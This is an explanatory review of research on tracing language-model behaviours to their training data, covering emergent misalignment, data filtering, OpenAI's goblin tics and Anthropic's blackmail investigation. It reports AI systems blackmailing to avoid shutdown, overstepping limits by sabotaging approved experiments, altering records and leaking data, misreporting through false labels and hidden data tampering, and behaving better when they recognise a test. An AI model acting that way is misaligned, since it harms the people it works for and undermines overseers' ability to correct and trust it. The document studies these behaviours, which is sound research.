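But a persona vector predicts only the trait it was built for. A vector for evil would probably not have predicted the 19th-century behavior. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search more widely, using a sparse autoencoder to find every feature that differs significantly between the preferred and rejected answers in a dataset. With this method, they discovered that training on Dolci, a popular open dataset, made a model easier to talk into giving harmful answers.

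In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predicted which prompts would elicit misalignment. Before fine-tuning a model, they ran it on the training prompts and averaged its activations. They then measured how far its activations on 822 other prompts, from real conversations with chatbots, were from this average. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers to it tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For answers given before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

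The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which are easier to predict than single prompts, and from whichever layer gave the best result. The distance also can't show whether a dataset will cause misalignment at all, since good and bad medical advice could have the same prompts. But the result fits well with the fishing trips.

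Li, Dai and colleagues think their results refute the idea that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona. When they rewrote the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, misalignment fell by about half on average. In one model, the direction associated with misalignment after training on insecure code was almost unrelated to the direction after training on bad medical advice, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it *more* misaligned. These results are strong evidence against a single evil persona that explains every case, but weaker evidence against persona features in general, because Vetter and colleagues found several in the same model, each producing its own kind of bad answer.

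Developers can also predict how far a behaviour will spread from how strongly the model has learned it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one field and tested them in others. If *p*<sub>in</sub> is the rate of bad answers in the training field and *p*<sub>out</sub> the rate in another field, they found that

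Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>out</sub>) ≈ *α* + *β*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>in</sub>),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose that *α* is −0.5 and *β* is 0.6 (these values are invented). A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would then give them to about 31% of questions about home repairs, and one at 84% would be at about 54%.

For each pair of fields, roughly the same line fitted different models and most training settings. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted one model's results from the others', the line typically explained 94% of the variation in flattery but only 67% in unsafe answers. One model's unsafe behaviour spread from sports to medicine much less than the line predicted. Training only the last few layers also made unsafe behaviour spread less, so the same data can have different effects depending on which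 weights are trained.

The line is useful only after someone has measured *α* and *β*, which requires testing other models in the new field. A hospital could use it for a new clinic if other models had already been tested at similar clinics, but not for the first clinic of its kind.

### What a misalignment rate measures

All these predictions are about scores that language models assign, and several papers from 2026 question those scores. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The rules also vary between papers. Vetter and colleagues excluded answers that scored below 50 for coherence, while *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) excluded only those below 30.

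Vetter and colleagues scored the harmful and harmless versions of their models in the same way and still found a gap of at least 16 percentage points, so the choice of judge can't explain the main finding. But that choice does make it risky to compare rates between papers, or to take a rate of 5% very seriously.

Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unusual data. The misalignment rate was 5.9% after training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. They treat these figures as a baseline that other experiments have to exceed. But Tan and colleagues had used the same kind of data about tastes, and their control, in which the tastes were popular, produced no misalignment. Something about unpopular tastes seems to affect the model, so the misalignment may be another surprising side effect and not just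 noise.

Even a difference in answer length can mislead researchers. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a few good examples could realign a misaligned model almost immediately. But the good and bad examples differed in length, and this explained most of the effect. When the lengths were equalised, training could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again.

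A single rate also doesn't show what kind of misbehaviour a model has learned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed. Someone who correctly predicted the overall rate might therefore still be wrong about which users were at risk. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to the random seed.

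## What happens when the supposed source is removed or recreated

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the data and then looked at what the model had learned. Someone who traces a feature in a finished model works backwards to a guess about its source. If the guess is right, removing the source from the training data should weaken the feature, and training on more of it should strengthen the feature.

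Neither test is conclusive. Removing the supposed source may have no effect because the model can learn the same thing from other data, as with the induction heads that still formed after researchers deleted the training samples that most influenced them. Training on the supposed source may also strengthen a feature that the model first learned from something else. If the hospital trained its model further on pictures from a stationery catalogue, the ruler feature would probably get stronger, even though the original data contained no catalogues.

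### Training on documents that activate a feature

Vetter and colleagues showed through steering experiments that persona features can cause misalignment, and they also tried to recreate the features' sources. Of the 126 features they steered with in four open models, 25 made a well-behaved model misaligned. Subtracting a feature could repair a misaligned model. In a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, subtracting a feature for megalomaniac declarations cut the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 0.4%.

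To trace 23 of these features, the researchers ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature on average. The top documents for villain features included fan pages about fictional characters and first-person accounts of abuse. For sarcasm features, the top documents contained mockery on many subjects.

The developers of the four models haven't published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues used an open collection as a proxy. Nobody knows whether the models were trained on these documents. The attribution is also only correlational, like any ranking by activation.

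They then fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for each of its features. In 21 of the 23 cases the feature became more active, as expected from the trace. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because they had chosen documents that activate the feature, and a model that learns to write such text will probably use the feature more, whatever originally produced the feature. In their comparison with random documents, they measured misaligned answers, not feature activity.

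Misaligned behaviour was harder to recreate. For three features, the team started from the top 50,000 documents, used language models to score them for quality and harmful content, and had a model write a question that each document could answer. They kept the 1,000 best pairs. In one version, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the human-written text while preserving its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs did not reliably produce misalignment, and it often made the models incoherent. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

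In the other version, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as a starting point for a new question and answer. After fine-tuning on these synthetic dialogues, up to 10.42% of Gemma 3 27B's answers were misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent. With synthetic dialogues based on random documents, 3.96% were misaligned for the same model and learning rate.

The subject matter of the villain documents seems to have some effect, but only when the documents are dialogues or use a chatbot's wording, and the experiment can't separate those two. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the dialogues merely link a villain from pretraining to the model's role as an assistant.

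The gap between 10.42% and 3.96% calls for caution. The larger figure is 25 answers out of 240, all from one fine-tuned model answering eight questions. Three similar comparisons went the same way, but none was statistically significant by itself. Harmful content may also explain part of the gap, because the team selected the villain pairs partly for harmful content but seems to have used nearly all of the random documents it sampled. Gemma 2 9B also became more misaligned when fine-tuned on dialogues based on the documents for Gemma 3's feature (up to 10.83%) than on those for its own (up to 7.08%). This suggests the experiment found text that is good at making chatbots misbehave, and that text may have little to do with where Gemma 2's feature came from.

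### Removing the data blamed for a behaviour

In July 2026 Rosser and Lee reported a series of removal tests. They took a copy of OLMo 3 7B from before its developers had turned it into a chatbot, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data the developers used. They chose seven behaviours that had become more common:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
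- citing ethical theories
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests

The researchers used four methods to score how much each fine-tuning example contributed to each behaviour: a language model's judgement of the example, a simple classifier applied to its activations, a comparison of how fine-tuning had changed the activations, and an influence score computed with EK-FAC. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, fine-tuned again, and compared the result with removing the same number at random.

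For every behaviour except refusal, removing targeted examples generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing random ones, and often reduced it less. About 0.2% of the examples contained the word "valid" together with a word like "feelings", but removing 10% of the examples didn't make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid. Even fine-tuning only on coding problems brought out the six behaviours other than refusal, though bold text and validating feelings were less prominent.

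To check whether the scoring methods were simply bad, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share that was risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
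| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known source | 100% | 0% |

Three of the four methods worked well here, so their failure on the other behaviours is probably due to something about those behaviours. EK-FAC did little better than chance, even though it removed slightly more of the risky advice than the method based on changes in activations. This suggests that the bad examples it left behind were especially harmful.

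Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning might teach the behaviours through faint signals spread over all the data, or the model might already have them as part of an assistant-like character, which almost any chatbot data will bring out. They think the second is true of most of the behaviours. An intermediate stage of training had already included reasoning and instruction-following data, and for several behaviours, starting the model's reasoning with "Okay," closed much of the gap with the fine-tuned version. When they repeated two of the removal tests on a copy of the model from before that stage, filtering worked somewhat better, though still less well than they had expected.

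One objection in the comments, which the researchers accepted, was that the experiment concerns fine-tuning and shows nothing about filtering pretraining data. Another concerned Rosser and Lee's finding that just as many of the model's answers used bold after they stripped the bold markers from training examples. A reader who quickly tried to reproduce this found that stripping the markers from the right examples did reduce the use of bold. The reader also found that the starting model used bold in 69% of its answers rather than 29%, which would mean that fine-tuning accounts for less of the bold text. The shortened fine-tuning is also a limitation, because the resulting model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released version.

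### Influential examples of bad advice

Influence scores can work better than they did in that check. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to test questions were then misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. They retrained the model 12 times for each test, with different starting weights and data orders, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

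All the examples were bad advice, so the scores must have reflected differences among them. Paulo and colleagues couldn't identify those differences. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by those qualities had less effect than choosing them by influence.

The rankings also varied between models. Scores from OLMo models trained with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations for bad advice about cars were between 0.3 and 0.6, and some for career and educational advice were negative. A clinic therefore couldn't safely rely on a trace from another hospital's model, even if both hospitals had used the same photographs.

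### Changing the answers instead of deleting them

Deleting a training example removes what it taught, but doesn't teach the model anything else. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deletion with rewriting by studying whether four small open models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence scores to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. They then deleted these examples, counted them double or rewrote their answers.

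When Luo and colleagues deleted the examples or counted them double, the effects were weak and sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to comply made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

The same approach made one model better at refusing harmful requests. Rewriting influential answers as refusals raised its score on a set of harmful requests from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random answers left the score almost unchanged. But the model also began to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its score on those fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

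These results show that influence scores can identify good training examples to edit when changing a model's behaviour, but not that those examples produced the behaviour in the first place. Rewriting an example's answer introduces a new cause, which can change the behaviour wherever it came from. For instance, a hospital might relabel some photographs and so train its model to ignore rulers. It would have fixed the fault without learning how it arose.

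A related experiment comes closer to testing the origin. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers), researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was really 2026 when a larger Gemini model had written the answers, but mostly didn't when other developers' models had answered the same prompts.

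The researchers then looked at the prompts where an answer mentioned a date, about 7% of the total. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the other models' answers removed the habit, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail in a highly contrived test, using the roughly 5% of prompts where an answer involved role play.

A deletion test alone would have suggested that the answers mentioning dates had nothing to do with the habit. Google DeepMind suggests that when clear examples of a behaviour are missing, milder examples elsewhere in the data may take their place, or the remaining answers may still imply the same character. In the hospital's case, deleting photographs with rulers is like deleting the prompts, and editing the rulers out is more like swapping the answers. Deletion only leaves the model with less evidence for the ruler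 rule, while the edited photographs would give it evidence against the rule by showing tumours without rulers.

### Knowledge that stays missing

Filtering has worked much better on specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others without documents that might contain dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final training stage. On questions used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance when there were no multiple-choice options to exploit. Filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge.

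The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of text about the subject that had been filtered out. The models improved but still knew less than the unfiltered one. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's short account of the work, the team calls this resistance rather than robustness because it expects that enough good data would eventually restore the knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, had similar success removing medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens out of the training data. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. It slowed the largest models' learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

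In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute that the missing data explain why the filtered biology models relearned the subject slowly. They point out that safe data can still support the task. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien writes that Anthropic reached the same broad conclusion as *Deep Ignorance* using different methods, but that this is hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

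### Why only some sources can be removed

O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation for these mixed results. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so developers can remove its source. A propensity, such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can come from almost anywhere. They point to earlier attempts to filter out toxic text, which did not reliably make models safer. *Alignment Pretraining* fits this too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained with and without existing discussion of AI, in both cases with added synthetic text meant to encourage good behaviour. Filtering gave marginal gains at first, and the difference largely disappeared after later training. (The added text may have left little for filtering to improve.)

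The studies may have reached different results because they filtered different stages of training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data, while Rosser and Lee filtered only the last stage, when the model may already have learned the behaviours. Filtering only the fine-tuning data would presumably fail to remove a well-known fact too. The amount of data removed can't explain the difference, since Rosser and Lee removed a larger share.

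Some results also don't fit a simple division between knowledge and propensities. Refusal is a propensity, but Rosser and Lee removed it by filtering out the examples they had blamed for it. When they added those examples to the coding problems, the model began refusing again, so the examples passed both the removal and recreation tests. Misalignment from risky financial advice is a very broad propensity, but removing the advice eliminated it. The Wikipedia model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained without the relevant sentences still got more than half of the facts right.

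The result seems to depend on whether the model has another way to learn the same thing, either from the remaining data or from earlier training. Specific knowledge often has no other source, while broad dispositions usually have one, though there are exceptions to both. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to teach a model a new fact and a new disposition at the same stage, from the same number of documents, and then remove each source.

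The hospital's ruler feature doesn't clearly belong to either group. Its source may be spread over thousands of photographs, but an engineer can see the rulers in them, which makes that source easier to separate than the source of a chatbot's politeness.

### What absence from the data shows

If filtering can keep knowledge out of a model, then knowing that something was absent from the training data might justify more confidence than knowing that it was present. It clearly does for something like a clinic's random six-digit door code. If the code never appeared in the training data, the model has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it on the first try in any new setting, until it gets some information about the code. Knowing that the code was present would not support such a precise prediction, because models don't memorize everything in their training data.

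A model could work out part of most knowledge, unlike a random code. A reader of O'Brien's post objected that a model that knows a lot of chemistry and biology ought to be able to infer what the filter removed, and that a model that can't isn't very smart. This objection will become stronger as models improve.

A new setting can also supply what the training data lacked. The filtered biology models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Anyone who trusted those models because of what they didn't know would have to reconsider once the models had a search tool.

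Showing that a subject was absent from the training data is also much harder than showing that it was present, because one document proves it was there but nobody can read billions of documents to rule it out. A filter that misses even a small share of the relevant documents may have no effect. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on a random 5% of their bad-advice examples (about 295), it became at least as misaligned as when they used all 5,900.

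For dispositions, the absence of examples from the training data shows even less about how a model will behave. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code that contained no praise of Nazis, but the model still praised them.

Even a well-established absence from the training data mainly helps predict what a model can't do, while the doctor needs to know what the tumour feature will do. If the hospital's photographs contained no rulers at all, that would be evidence against only one wrong rule. Photographs of tumours taken under varied conditions would be evidence against several, provided there were enough of them to affect what the model learned.

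## What developers learned by tracing behaviours in deployed models

A company that trains a model has the training data, the rewards and the saved checkpoints. When users or testers notice odd behaviour, the company can search these records for its source. OpenAI and Anthropic each published such an investigation in spring 2026. Both traced a behaviour rather than a feature inside the model, much as a hospital might ask why its model overdiagnoses cancer without asking what the tumour feature responds to.

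### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive generations of models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the source only after the habit grew again with GPT-5.4.

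The main clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, which gave the model standing instructions to be playful and undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI considered whether the models were copying an internet trend, but a trend should have affected all responses more evenly.

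The instructions could explain part of this, since a playful writer might mention goblins. OpenAI therefore also examined the rewards, using its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour the answers with those words. Nobody had meant to reward goblins, but they tended to appear with the playful style, as rulers did with tumours at the hospital.

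OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. Someone who knew exactly which reward was responsible, and when it applied, could still have wrongly expected the habit to stay within the Nerdy personality. (Tan and colleagues had found that instructions can stop a habit from spreading if they describe it. The Nerdy instructions asked for playfulness and didn't mention creatures, which may be why they didn't contain the goblins.)

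OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then made the habit stronger:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers mention creatures.
3. The model mentions creatures more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of these answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on them makes the model even more likely to mention creatures.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin, the reward doubles this rate in each generation, and the next model learns to match the resulting answers. With these invented numbers, the rate would be eight in 10,000 after three generations. If OpenAI then removed only the reward, the rate would stop rising but wouldn't fall, because the old answers would still be among the training examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words.

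OpenAI had already retired the Nerdy personality in March, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. That drop is weak evidence about the reward, since retiring the source of two thirds of the mentions would reduce them whatever their cause. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence because it never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training it before finding the source of the habit, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to telling the model not to mention them.

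The return of the goblins fits OpenAI's explanation, but OpenAI already knew about the return when it published the explanation, so this wasn't a successful prediction. Some other change in training could have made mentions of creatures more common both with and without the Nerdy instructions. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to train the same model without the Nerdy reward, and it doesn't report doing so. Still, the clustering and the audit of the rewards are good evidence that the reward contributed.

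### Three explanations for blackmail

Anthropic investigated behaviour it had seen in tests. In a 2025 study, it had put models from several companies in fictional situations designed to leave them no harmless way to achieve their goals. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case of a model doing this in real use.

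Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged this behaviour.
2. The behaviour had spread from other training, such as the training meant to make Claude more capable.
3. Safety training had not covered situations like this, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI would behave.

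They think the third is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model acts on its own, using tools such as email. The model may have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it accordingly.

Several experiments fit this explanation. In a related test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had partly attached good behaviour to the Claude character. The team also trained a model on 14 million tokens of new fiction about well-behaved AIs, and it misbehaved less in the tests, though the stories weren't written to be about blackmail. When the team added tool descriptions to its chat-based safety training, the model improved faster on the tests, even though the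 tools were useless for the tasks. That is roughly what one would expect if the lack of tools in the original training had been part of the problem.

The experiments are less decisive about the other two explanations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, describes putting a smaller Claude model through a reduced version of its later training. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If this training had been encouraging misbehaviour, it should have risen. But the reduced version focused on safety training, and Kutasov and colleagues likewise used only tasks that targeted harmlessness when they studied the effect of reinforcement learning. A fault in the coding tasks, for example, might not have shown up in either experiment, so the results are much stronger evidence against the first explanation than against the second.

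Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive as often as Claude Opus 4 did, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80% of runs. A mistake only in Anthropic's rewards couldn't explain the other companies' results, though several companies might have made similar mistakes.

### Whether science fiction was the cause

The press reported a simpler story. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) both mention fiction in the headline. They had some basis for this, since Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes a post in which the company said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical account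 is more cautious, stating that the model "most likely learned" its expectations about AIs from science fiction.

Even if the model learned to blackmail from pretraining, it needn't have learned it from science fiction. Pretraining text also contains thrillers, court reports and gossip, any of which could teach a model that cornered people resort to blackmail. To test whether science fiction was the source, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without stories about evil AI and check whether it still blackmails. Kutasov and colleagues report no such experiment. Training on stories about good AIs can't settle the question, because new training can change a behaviour wherever it came from. The Next Web calls the science fiction explanation plausible but says it is harder to tell whether it is complete.

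### Training close to the test and far from it

To stop the blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios like the test, called honeypots, that tempt a model to do something unethical to further its goal. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers that resisted the temptation, then measured its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

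| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, with answers that resist | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with answers that also discuss values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% is surprising, because every answer in that dataset showed the right behaviour in a situation very like the test. Adding reasons to the answers helped far more. In the last dataset, the model advises a user about a dilemma instead of facing one itself. For example, a user asks whether a power company should let software respond to cyberattacks without human approval, and the model gives a considered answer. This dataset worked as well as the large honeypot dataset, with about a 28th of the text.

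The two approaches differed more on a broader assessment, in which an automated tester looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on honeypots brought no comparable gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training close to the test also made the test less useful, because a low score became weak evidence of how the model behaved elsewhere.

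The advice dataset was unlike the test, but its answers were also unusually good, because Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, slightly higher than with the plain honeypots. The quality of the answers therefore seems to explain most of the improvement on the tests. Using situations unlike the test may explain why the improvement carried over to other settings, though the experiments don't separate the two effects very well.

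In another experiment, the team trained on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that started out better behaved because of such documents remained better behaved than the others throughout later reinforcement learning.

### Newer models in new scenarios

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. If the repair fixed the general problem, these models should also behave well in situations that played no part in its design.

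In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in four other simulated situations. In one, a model working as a research assistant objected to an experiment that its team had approved, and could stop or alter it without permission. In another, a company founder asked the model for help that amounted to hiding a suspicious payment from investors. In a third, the model worked at an AI company that seemed to be publishing a false safety result, and could leak confidential information.

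The remaining task was to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because following it would support mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse. The table shows how often four of the newer Claude models did the wrong thing.

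| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Altered company records | Leaked information | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74% |

These Claude models always told the team when they interfered with the experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it secretly replaced the data that the experiment depended on with zeros.

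The theory that Claude blackmailed because it had learned to imitate self-interested AIs from science fiction wouldn't have predicted the wrong labels. With a prompt in which developers would instead train against transcripts labelled "compliant", Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, although the transcripts and the correct label hadn't changed. So the models often gave a false label to protect refusals that they treated as morally right. This might be a side effect of teaching models to act on ethical reasons, but nobody has tested that.

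Lynch and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact rates. They searched for situations where models would fail, often adjusting the details for particular models, and chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to give weight to. The results therefore don't measure how often such failures happen in real use or which company's models are safest. They do show that a perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't rule out other serious misbehaviour.

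The perfect score may also depend partly on models recognising the test. Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment in which suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being in an evaluation raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. The suppression could have disturbed the model in other ways, but the original 0% rate looks less reassuring as a result.

### Checking a developer's explanation

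In both investigations, the companies also investigated themselves and decided what to publish, so readers can't know how many other investigations failed to find a source or found an embarrassing one. OpenAI explained the goblins only after part of the story was public. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that earlier the same week, OpenAI had released a file containing its instruction to GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

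Outsiders can check some claims about how a model behaves, but claims about the origins of that behaviour are harder to check. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a study for a British government institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models frequently refused to take part. But nobody outside OpenAI can count how often goblins appear in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, or retrain the model without the Nerdy reward.

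The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for one such investigation. An outside team that also had access to the training data could test the companies' explanations properly.

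### Repair and assurance

Knowing a behaviour's origin helps much more with repairing a known fault than with assurance, which means having good reason to believe that the model will behave well in untested settings. A developer can check a repair by measuring the behaviour again, so the explanation behind the repair can be incomplete, or even wrong, as long as it works.

Knowing roughly when a behaviour began is sometimes enough for developers to address it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that, partway through its reinforcement learning, began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. The behaviour had apparently spread from training tasks that did mention one. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned it, discarding three days of training, and changed the tasks.

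A developer can also make progress without finding the origin. In 2026, several Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises, after a set-up mistake connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept explaining away evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic looked for the source of this biased reasoning and found milder versions in the training records. These didn't become more common as training went on, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause.

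Anthropic found that extra training tasks helped reduce biased reasoning in Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model from the same checkpoint, one with tasks that taught it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for giving up when a task was impossible. In later tests, this version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic released. The company had dropped the extra tasks partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now considers dropping them a mistake.

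Recreating a fault can also suggest a repair, but it doesn't show what caused the original fault. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. It then tested the model in a simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the released Claude models that Anthropic tested did so. This is a good reason to remove such tasks from training. Anthropic suspects that flawed tasks contributed to its own incidents, but says they aren't the sole cause.

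Assurance is harder because it depends on the faults that the investigation didn't find. Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't reveal how severely Mythos 5 could misbehave, because none combined a supposedly simulated exercise with signs of a real target and no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such a test, which should help it catch this fault in future models. But the company can't tell from an explanation of one fault which other situations its tests leave out.

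An explanation can still guide the search for related faults. Once OpenAI knew about the goblins, it looked for similar words in the training data and found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Similarly, a hospital that had traced a fault to rulers in its photographs could look for coins and pen marks.
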